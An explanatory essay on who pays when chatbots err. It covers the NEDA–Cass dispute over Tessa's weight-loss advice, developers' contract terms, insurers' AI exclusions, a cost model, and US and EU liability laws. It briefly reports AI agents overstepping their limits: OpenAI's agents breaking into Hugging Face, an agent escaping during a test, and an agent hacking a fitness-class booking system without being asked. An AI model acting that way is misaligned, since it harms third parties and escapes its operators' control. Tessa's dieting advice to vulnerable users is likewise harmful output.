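A business that has to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake may try to recover the money from its supplier. Whether it can depends mostly on their contract, which the customer has never seen. The two may also disagree about which of them caused the mistake, as a charity and its supplier did in 2023.

### The Tessa dispute

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website from February 2022. University researchers had written the original program with NEDA's funding, and a company called Cass, formerly X2AI, ran the software.

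*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the original Tessa as rule-based, meaning it chose among replies people had written in advance. These replies could also go wrong. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to "take a moment to pat yourself on the back". The researchers found such faults by reading transcripts at least once a month for six months, which took them 60 hours at most. They warned that even a finished program needs regular review, because later changes can cause new faults. They also warned that the people who write the content and the company that runs the software need clear expectations of each other.

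Later in 2022, Cass added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa's suggestions included "healthy eating habits", and when Maxwell asked for details, it advised her to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later.

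NEDA first blamed outsiders. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Tessa had been "attacked", and told HuffPost that Cass had reported bad actors trying to trick the chatbot. In a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, she said traffic had risen by 600 per cent and 0.1 per cent of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, had been off-message. Many people were testing Tessa that week, after news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, but Maxwell's question was hardly a trick, since it was the kind Tessa was meant to answer.

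The parties then disagreed about who had approved the new feature:

- *Cass.* Its founder, Michiel Rauws, said the feature was part of a "systems upgrade" that NEDA's contract covered. He told The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that the generated answers carried disclaimers, and that Tessa had recommended consulting a healthcare provider about the weight-loss advice.
- *NEDA.* Thompson said that nobody had told the charity about the changes and that it "did not and would not have approved them". It believed that Tessa was still running on the original program. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* quotes her as saying that the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming".
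- *The researchers.* Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said that the version they built "couldn't go off the rails". In KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*, she guessed that there had been a bug or that a ChatGPT-like feature had been switched on.

Rauws and Thompson could both be right. A contract can permit upgrades in general terms, and a charity can sign it without imagining that an upgrade might replace scripted answers with generated ones. Cass still seems more at fault, because it knew what it was changing and who Tessa's users were, and it could have simply emailed NEDA to ask. The AI Incident Database lists Cass as both developer and deployer, which seems fair because Cass also operated the service.

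NEDA did have some warning. In October 2022 it forwarded screenshots to Cass that showed Tessa telling the head of another eating-disorder charity to choose fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Cass quickly removed the wording. Rauws said it came from the scripted part of Tessa, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it, so nobody has accepted responsibility for it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023. Thompson did not know which incident he meant. Even if Rauws is right, NEDA could have reported the answer without knowing how the software had produced it.

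*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of users' messages and sometimes answered them badly. Chan and colleagues had themselves called it a hybrid. But choosing the wrong scripted reply is a different fault from generating a diet plan, and only generating the plan required the feature that NEDA says it didn't know about.

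### What developers' standard terms require

Neither Cass nor NEDA appears to have sued the other. If either had, a court or arbitrator would have started with the contract. The large developers' published standard terms for business customers put most of the risk of wrong answers on the deployer.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the deployer, as OpenAI's customer, "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating whether they are accurate. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also require the customer to warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Such a warning conflicts with the purpose of a customer-service bot, just as New York City's disclaimer conflicted with the purpose of its MyCity bot.

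In a *disclaimer*, the developer declines to promise that the product will work well. Both companies supply their services "as is", and neither promises accurate answers. OpenAI does promise that its services will broadly match their documentation, but a deployer has little to complain about under that promise if the documentation warns that the model makes mistakes.

A *liability cap* limits what one company can recover from the other. OpenAI and Anthropic generally set it at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, while Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. If a pet-shop chain paid $3,000 a year for its model and owed its customers $50,000, it could normally recover no more than $3,000 from the developer, and only after proving that the developer broke a promise or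 a legal duty. NEDA paid nothing for Tessa, so it would have recovered nothing under such a cap.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other side's costs when a third party sues. Both developers will defend customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Neither offers the same protection against claims over false or dangerous answers. OpenAI's customers must also cover its costs from claims related to the applications they build. If the pet-shop chain had signed those terms and the cat's owner sued OpenAI, the chain would have to pay for OpenAI's lawyers and any damages. Anthropic's customers have to cover less, mainly claims about the data they supply and their breaches of its rules. The caps do not limit these indemnities, so a deployer may owe its developer far more than it could recover from it.

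There is a reasonable case for treating copyright claims differently from wrong answers. The developer chose the training data and can estimate the risk of a copyright claim, while the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the customer sells, such as flea drops or novels. But this argument doesn't cover every wrong answer. If the developer runs a veterinary filter and it fails, only the developer could have tested it.

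The developers have extended the same approach to agents, software that acts for its user. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, state of its agents, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". OpenAI therefore assigns responsibility for an agent's actions to the customer rather than relying on the autonomous-AI defence.

Large customers can get better terms. In its terms for federal agencies, which the US government approved in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the requirement that the customer indemnify it and excluded injury or death caused by its own negligence from the liability cap. The first change may have had little to do with bargaining, because federal law generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended payments. The second is clearer evidence that OpenAI can accept a different division of risk. A pet-shop chain that accepts the standard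 terms has neither that legal protection nor a government's buying power.

The standard terms would not have prevented the Tessa dispute either. OpenAI must notify customers of an update only if it "materially reduces" what the service can do, and an upgrade that lets a scripted chatbot write its own answers expands it. A deployer in NEDA's position would need a contract that requires its consent before any change to how the chatbot produces replies and lets it test the new version first.

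These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so the cat's owner can still sue either company. The terms mostly decide which company pays in the end. Both developers also send disputes with customers to arbitration, which is usually private, so other deployers may never learn who won or why.

### Insurers start to exclude chatbots

A deployer that cannot recover its losses from its developer may turn to its insurer. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so companies could argue that it was covered. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are moving away from this ambiguity, sometimes by explicitly covering AI but more often by excluding it.

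In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one of them, CG 40 47, removes general liability coverage for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. The last category normally includes defamation, so the exclusion could affect a music school whose chatbot falsely calls a piano teacher a thief. It could also affect the pet-shop chain, because the law generally treats a cat as property. It would matter less to an airline that misstated its refund policy, since general liability insurance doesn't usually cover purely financial losses.

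Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the exclusions' definition of generative AI, which covers systems trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Tessa would probably have met that definition only after its upgrade. If NEDA had held a policy with this exclusion, it could have lost part of its cover through an upgrade it says it knew nothing about.

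Insurers can choose whether to add the exclusion. Jones Day (2026) says other policies may still cover AI losses, including cyber insurance and technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims that a technology product or service failed. But Lathrop GPM reports that some insurers have gone further and added "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover if AI is involved. Both firms advise businesses on insurance disputes, so they have some interest in making the problem sound urgent. Insurance Journal reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators to approve the new forms, though those requests don't show how many policies contain them.

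A few insurers sell cover designed for chatbot errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims over underperforming AI. It pays only if the system does worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent might qualify, but one whose accuracy had always been 85 per cent would not. This makes sense for the insurer, because expected errors are a running cost rather than a risk. The deployer still has to prevent its chatbot's ordinary mistakes or pay for them.

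### Forty deployers and one developer

An invented example shows how the division of costs affects the number of errors. A developer supplies one model to 40 deployers. Each deployer's chatbot makes 100 errors a year, and each error costs a customer $500, so customers lose 40 × 100 × $500 = $2,000,000 a year.

Each deployer can remove 80 per cent of its errors for $10,000 a year, perhaps by testing the chatbot and correcting its product sheets. The developer can halve every deployer's errors for $100,000 a year by improving the model. If both act, each deployer has 10 of its 100 errors left (100 × 0.5 × 0.2), which cost its customers $5,000.

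| Who bears the loss | Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, because neither company pays | Nobody | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| The developer, for every error | Only the developer | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| The deployers, for every error | Only the deployers | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| The deployers, but the developer reimburses any loss its own precaution would have prevented | Both | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |

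The standard contracts come closest to the third row. Each deployer owes its customers $50,000 a year if it does nothing, so it spends $10,000 to avoid $40,000 of that. The developer owes nothing, so it has no direct reason to spend $100,000 on improving the model. It would do so if a law or an indemnity made it pay for everything instead, but the deployers would then stop taking precautions, which prevent more errors than the developer's improvements do.

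The last row needs a rule based on fault. Once the deployers have acted, improving the model would prevent a further $200,000 of losses for $100,000. If the developer fails to improve the model, a court makes the developer reimburse that $200,000, so improving it is cheaper. The deployers still pay for all other errors and so keep taking care. A contract could do the same if the developer promised a certain error rate and paid for any errors above it.

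The companies could also reach the same outcome by bargaining. Under the standard contracts, improving the model would save each deployer another $5,000 a year and cost the developer only $2,500 per deployer, so both sides would gain if the developer improved the model and raised its price by, say, $4,000. If the developer were liable for everything, it could cover only deployers who took precautions. OpenAI already sets a similar condition on its copyright indemnity, which excludes customers who ignored its filters.

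Splitting every loss between the developer and the deployer can fail to give both a reason to take precautions. Suppose that, once the developer has acted, a deployer's precaution costs $10,000 and saves $20,000. The deployer will then act only if it bears more than half of the loss. Likewise, if the deployers have already acted, the developer will act only if it bears more than half. Both can't bear more than half, and with an even split each side only breaks even on its precaution.

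That result depends on there being only 40 deployers. With 400, the developer's $100,000 would prevent $2,000,000 of remaining losses instead of $200,000, so the developer would act if it bore just over 5 per cent of the loss. Both sides would then act if the deployers bore 75 per cent and the developer 25 per cent. Large developers have far more than 400 business customers, so even a modest share of liability might change their decisions a good deal.

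A liability cap can remove the developer's incentive to improve the model. Suppose the last rule in the table applies, but each of the 40 deployers can recover no more than the $1,000 it pays in annual fees. The developer then owes at most $40,000, so it will pay that rather than spend $100,000 on the model. The improvement is worthwhile for the developer only if the cap is above $2,500 per deployer.

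If everyone blames the model and neither company pays, customers bear the whole $2,000,000, as the first row shows, and neither company saves anything by preventing errors. The total is $1,300,000 a year more than in the best result, even though the companies are better off financially than under any other rule. Customers who notice the errors may leave, which would give the companies some reason to act, but many won't notice until long afterwards.

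### When the figures change

In the example, everyone knows what each precaution costs and achieves. A deployer that cannot inspect the model may not know why it makes errors or whether the developer has already fixed some of them. If a $10,000 precaution removes less than 20 per cent of its errors, the deployer saves less than it spends, so it will sensibly do nothing. If deployers had to pay for everything, the full $2,000,000 loss would then occur, although the developer could have prevented half of it for $100,000. This is the best argument for giving developers some liability.

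A developer has the opposite problem if it cannot see how deployers use the model. Its engineers don't know a shop's refund policy, and privacy terms limit what they may do with customers' conversations. Anthropic, for example, is not allowed to train its models on those conversations. A developer that had to pay for every error but couldn't tell a careful clinic from a careless one might charge both the same high price, or forbid medical uses.

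The two precautions may also catch the same mistakes. In the table, the developer's improvement is assumed to remove half of the errors the deployers leave. If it removes less than a quarter of them, it saves less than the $100,000 it costs, and the cheapest arrangement is for the deployers to act alone.

Another assumption is that every customer who loses $500 gets it back. If fewer than a quarter of them claim and the developer has not acted, a precaution costs the deployer more than it saves, even if the deployer is liable for everything, unless a regulator can also fine the deployer. Insurance can weaken the incentive too, because a deployer with full cover at a fixed premium gains nothing from reducing errors. Insurers can preserve the incentive by charging careful deployers less or leaving deployers to pay part of each claim.

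Finally, every error in the example costs the same. Tessa's roughly 25 bad messages would be a tiny error rate, but one of them might reach someone already starving herself. For harms like that, the average loss is a poor guide to how much care is worth taking, and a deployer may not be able to afford the worst case.

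## What statutes say about who answers

A developer and a deployer can agree by contract how to share a loss, but legislators can decide what each company owes the public and which defenses neither may use. Some recent laws leave existing duties unchanged and only stop a company from blaming the AI. Others impose new duties on companies in a particular role, such as the "provider" in EU law or the "operator" in California's rules on companion chatbots.

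### Utah's rule on consumer protection

Utah passed its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, *S.B. 149*, in March 2024. Under the Act, a business accused of breaking one of the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI "made the violative statement", carried out the illegal act or helped with it. The rule does not single out developers or deployers, but in practice it mostly affects deployers because they deal with consumers.

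The rule covers only the laws that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it would not help a piano teacher suing for defamation or a family suing over a death. It also doesn't make a business liable for every wrong answer. An airline in Utah could still argue that its chatbot's statement was true, or that it did not break the consumer law in question.

The act also made businesses disclose their use of AI in some situations. Legislators narrowed that duty in 2025 to high-risk interactions, such as medical or financial advice, and to cases where the consumer explicitly asks, according to an updated version of BABL AI's *Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024). The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* (2025) kept the ban on blaming the AI in almost the same words. It also created a safe harbour for businesses that make certain disclosures, but this appears to protect them only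 from penalties for failing to disclose, not from liability for a false statement. The act will expire on 1 July 2027 unless legislators extend it again.

At the same time, Utah provided that users can be criminally responsible if they commit a crime with generative AI or intentionally prompt it to commit one, according to StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024). Legislators were apparently closing the loophole before anyone had used it. There is no sign that the British Columbia tribunal's ruling against Air Canada, a month before the act became law, influenced them.

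### What California's AB 316 bars

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further because it applies to civil lawsuits in general. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). This rules out the autonomous-AI defence for both developers and deployers.

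The law expressly leaves other defences available, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. If the owner of the poisoned cat sued the pet-shop chain in California, the chain's lawyer could make some arguments but not others:

- *Autonomy (barred).* The model came up with the half dose by itself, so the chain is not responsible.
- *Causation (allowed).* The cat had also eaten rat poison and would have died anyway.
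- *Foreseeability (allowed).* No careful company could have expected an answer like this one.
- *Others' fault (allowed).* The developer's filter failed, and the owner ignored the warning on the packet.

Defendants could use foreseeability to revive the barred defence that the model acted on its own. A lawyer might argue that nobody can predict what a language model will generate, which is nearly the same claim. Courts will have to distinguish evidence about what the company could have known from claims about the model's independence. The distinction may not matter much in most cases, because judges such as Conway in *Garcia* have asked whether the general risk was foreseeable, and it usually is.

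AB 316 does not create a duty or make anyone liable without fault. A claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong, and a company that took proper care can still win. It also doesn't affect the misuse defence, which is the one OpenAI pleaded against the Raines. Since a defendant may still point to the fault of "any other person or entity", jurors who can't assign fault to the AI may assign it to the victim instead, as some participants did in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

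The law's practical effect is probably modest. The law firm Baker Botts says some AI developers have tried the barred argument, but good examples are hard to find. Air Canada did not really make the argument, and the cosmetic clinic that did was a deployer in Germany. Still, a clear rule has few drawbacks and saves claimants from arguing the point in every case.

California's Assembly passed a first version of AB 316 by 70 votes to 1 in May 2025 (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). The Senate then amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence companies could still use. The Assembly passed the final version by 78 to 0 that September (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while a federation of labour unions supported it (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316*).

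The law doesn't mention any specific incident. Its sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, work on harm to children and on social media, so they may have had cases like Sewell Setzer's in mind. But the text is general enough to cover a refund dispute or a car crash.

### Providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. One company can be both. The clinic in Recklinghausen hired a firm to build its chatbot, so it might count as both provider and deployer if it offered the chatbot under its own name.

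The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of the training data, write instructions, design the system so people can supervise it, and monitor it after release. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs and appoint competent people to supervise it. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider.

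This division matches what each party controls fairly closely. A bank can't inspect the training data behind the system that scores its loan applicants, and the system's developer can't see whether the bank's staff ever question a score.

A deployer takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system
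- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The last of these matters most for chatbots. If the pet-shop chain used a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though another company built the chatbot. The original provider would normally have to give the chain information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. This gives developers another reason to forbid such uses in their terms, as they already do.

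Most customer-service and companion chatbots are not high-risk under the Act. The main duty for them falls on the provider, who must design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This would address one of Megan Garcia's complaints, that Characters insisted they were real people, but not false answers about refunds or medical qualifications. The Act also bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their age in ways likely to cause significant harm, which could matter in a case like Sewell's. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

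The EU has postponed much of the AI Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duty to disclose AI interactions took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, but that a new regulation moved the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems back 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duties that the Act divides most carefully between providers and deployers are therefore not yet in force.

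The amending package also included a ban on "nudification" tools, which generate sexualised images of real people. EU lawmakers agreed to the ban in the same year that Grok produced such images in large numbers, and the two are very likely connected.

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the money does not go to the person the system harmed. That person has to seek compensation under a separate liability law.

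### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985. Like the old one, it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. It clearly covers AI and other software, according to Inside Privacy, and applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026.

*Manufacturer* here includes providers of AI systems and, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell another firm's AI agent under their own brand. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original maker's control can also become liable as a manufacturer. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) applies this to software developers who rebuild an open-source program and sell it as their own. He thinks a business that only uses AI internally, such as a tax adviser who drafts letters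 with ChatGPT, does not become a manufacturer.

Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the injured person can sometimes also sue importers, suppliers or online platforms, which is useful when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. For a chatbot, that could be the developer of the model, so a European family would have a clearer basis for suing a supplier than Garcia had for suing Google. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to the injured person, though it may recover money from its suppliers.

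The directive deals quite directly with Matthias's lift, which changed its own settings after installation and stranded an executive. A manufacturer could previously escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it sold the product, but it can no longer do so if the defect comes from software or updates still under its control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, so courts don't have to decide who deserved the blame. However, the directive doesn't cover harm such as the executive's missed meeting.

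Claimants will also find it easier to get evidence, because courts can order companies to disclose it in a form that people can understand. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one, and the company then has to disprove it. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI in Georgia partly because he could not show what the company should have done differently. A claimant under the directive would not need to prove carelessness, and might not need to identify the exact fault.

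Manufacturers can still use the *development risk defence*, which protects a company if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Microsoft's chief technology officer made a similar argument about Bing when he said that its behaviour was impossible to discover in the lab. But the legal test is whether anyone could have known about the defect, not just the company's own staff, so the complaint from India in November 2022 would have weakened Microsoft's argument. The defence might succeed for a new kind of failure, but it should not work for invented facts, because every developer already warns about them.

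### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover lost money on its own. ActuIA contrasts it with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses that their AI agents cause. The directive would not change that. Applied to similar events in Europe today, it would reach only some of the best-known chatbot cases:

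| Harm | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A user's death, as alleged in *Raine* | Yes, if a defect in the chatbot caused it | Death and injury are covered |
| The poisoned cat | Perhaps | A pet is normally property, but the bad advice may not count as a defect |
| Moffatt's overpriced tickets | No | Moffatt lost only money |
| The piano teacher's cancelled lessons | No | Harm to reputation and income is not covered |

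The EU's product liability directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

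A chatbot's advice about flea drops looks very similar, and a developer would certainly say so. The owner could answer that the newspaper only printed the advice, while the chatbot generated it, so a flaw in the software caused the bad advice. That seems the better argument, because companies sell chatbots for their ability to generate answers. But European courts have not yet decided the question, and they may distinguish design from content, as Conway did in *Garcia*.

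### How many states are ready

The EU's Product Liability Directive works mainly through national law, which member states must change by 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

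Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria had only a ministerial draft on 4 December. He sensibly advises Austrian software makers to act as if the new rules already applied. Victims in a state that is late to adopt the directive may have to use the old law or hope that judges interpret it generously, because they generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company.

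The rules should be much the same everywhere once states adopt them, because the directive mostly forbids stricter or weaker national versions. Some differences will remain. Finland does not allow the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that could help claimants benefit from the presumptions.

Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Chatbots change so often that the new rules may cover many of them within months. A company might argue that an update was not substantial, but that would be difficult if the update was a new model it had advertised as a great improvement.

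### Why the AI Liability Directive failed

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depended on fault. They would still have had to prove that a company had breached a duty, but a court could then have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. A court could also have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. The directive might have helped people who suffered financial loss or discrimination, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

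The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, officially because it saw no prospect that the member states and the European Parliament would agree. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, connects the withdrawal with a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations may be true, since a proposal that is unlikely to pass is an obvious one to drop when the aim is to have fewer laws.

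Members of the European Parliament resumed the argument in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

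Van Sparrentak's comparison suits deaths and injuries, but the new Product Liability Directive already treats those much as it treats an exploding charger. The comparison fits less well when a chatbot makes a false statement about a refund, because the shop that supplied the wrong policy may be more at fault than the company that made the model. Kokalari's reply is also weak, because the AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm and does little to compensate for it. The EU has also just delayed a large part of the Act, in a package on which Kokalari led Parliament's work.

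In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman afterwards suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap there, because it applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, and an agent that escapes during a test may be neither. Jahangir (2026) discussed this and other gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

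### Two American bills about developers

Two bills in the US Senate would treat developers' liability in nearly opposite ways. In September 2025 Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective design or missing warnings. A deployer would be similarly liable if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to make users give up these rights.

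The bill would settle by statute the question that Conway had to work out from cases about video games and the Lyft app. It came about two weeks after Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley, so their sons' deaths very likely influenced it.

The RISE Act, which the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect some developers from lawsuits over AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's abilities and limits, along with its main instructions, and keep both up to date. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or dishonestly. The professional would remain responsible for checking the output.

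The main argument for putting the duty on developers is that only they can change the model, and a small business cannot inspect what it has bought. Injured people are also more likely to recover money from a large developer than from a small deployer.

The main argument against holding the developer liable is that it can't see how each customer uses the model, whereas the deployer, or the professional who relies on the model, often knows much more about the consequences of a wrong answer.

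Lummis's bill relies on this second argument in the kind of case where it is strongest. A doctor who has read about a model's weaknesses may well notice a wrong dose. A 16-year-old will not read a technical document before confiding in a chatbot, but the bill would not cover that case. Even for doctors, the argument depends heavily on what the developer has to disclose. An error rate for children's doses might change what they check, but a statement that the model sometimes makes mistakes would not help them.

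Congress had passed neither bill by September 2026, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Senators have since also argued about agents that escape their developers' control.

### State laws on companion chatbots

States have moved faster. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, SB 243, which took effect on the same day as AB 316. It applies to the *operator*, the company that makes such a chatbot available to people in the state. The operator must:

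- tell users that the chatbot is AI if they might reasonably believe it is a person
- have a published procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

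Both laws place the duty on the company that offers the chatbot, regardless of who trained the model. This makes no difference for Character.AI or ChatGPT, because the company that offers each one also trained its model. But a small company that built a companion app on someone else's model could not excuse a missing procedure by arguing that the developer should have made the model safer.

California's law is one of the clearer examples of a statute shaped by an incident. Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, cited Sewell's death. Garcia publicly supported it, and its requirements resemble her complaints. The law doesn't cover customer-service bots, so it wouldn't help someone in Moffatt's position.

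### Florida's plan for criminal penalties

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed going beyond civil claims to criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots aid or abet crimes. According to *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (Reynolds, 2026), a company could be liable if it owned, controlled or distributed an AI product that "participates in a crime". The plan would target companies with "practical control" over the design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims, supervision by a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state.

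The 2025 shooting at Florida State University prompted the plan. Uthmeier was already running a criminal investigation into the gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT. He also cited chatbots that had encouraged users to kill themselves.

"Practical control" is a sensible test, and it could apply to both the developer and the deployer. The idea that a chatbot "participates" in a crime is more troubling, because serious crimes normally require intent or knowledge. A model has neither in law, and the company's staff may know nothing about the conversation. Legislators would have to define what the company itself must have known or neglected. Otherwise, it might face prosecution because its chatbot told a future gunman when a building was busy.

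Utah's criminal rule punishes a user who intentionally prompts an AI to commit an offence. It is much easier to apply than Florida's plan, which addresses the company's guilt. Florida legislators will not consider that plan until March 2027 unless there is a special session.

### Whether Congress will override the states

AI companies prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, and some members of Congress agree. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

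A draft House bill in June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In July, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reporting to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had passed committee by 17 September but none had reached the House floor.

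A ban like the one in the June draft would affect some state laws more than others. SB 243 regulates how a company runs a companion app, so it might survive. AB 316's survival is less certain. It limits what defendants can argue in court and does not regulate how anyone trains a model, but it refers to those who "developed" the AI, so a developer would probably argue that the ban covers AB 316. Ordinary negligence and product liability law, on which the Raines and most other families rely, does not mention AI and would be the hardest to describe as targeting it.

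## Whether the model itself should be held responsible

California, Utah and the EU impose duties on people and companies, but some lawyers and politicians have proposed giving duties, or even rights, to the AI system itself. The idea has become more topical with agents that can act on other people's computers, though it sounds odd for a chatbot that misstates a refund policy. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The user had not asked it to hack anything, and presumably neither had the developer.

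Anyone who wants to hold the model responsible has to explain what the penalty would be, who would pay and whom it would deter.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution asking the European Commission to consider a new legal status for robots. Under this proposal, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never acted on this proposal.

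A *legal person* is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies are the usual example, and they can pay for harm because somebody has put money into them. An electronic person would need money too, and the same resolution mentioned compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The victim would then have one obvious defendant. Someone who lost a place in the fitness class, for example, could claim against the agent without finding out whether the developer, the user or a badly built booking system was at fault.

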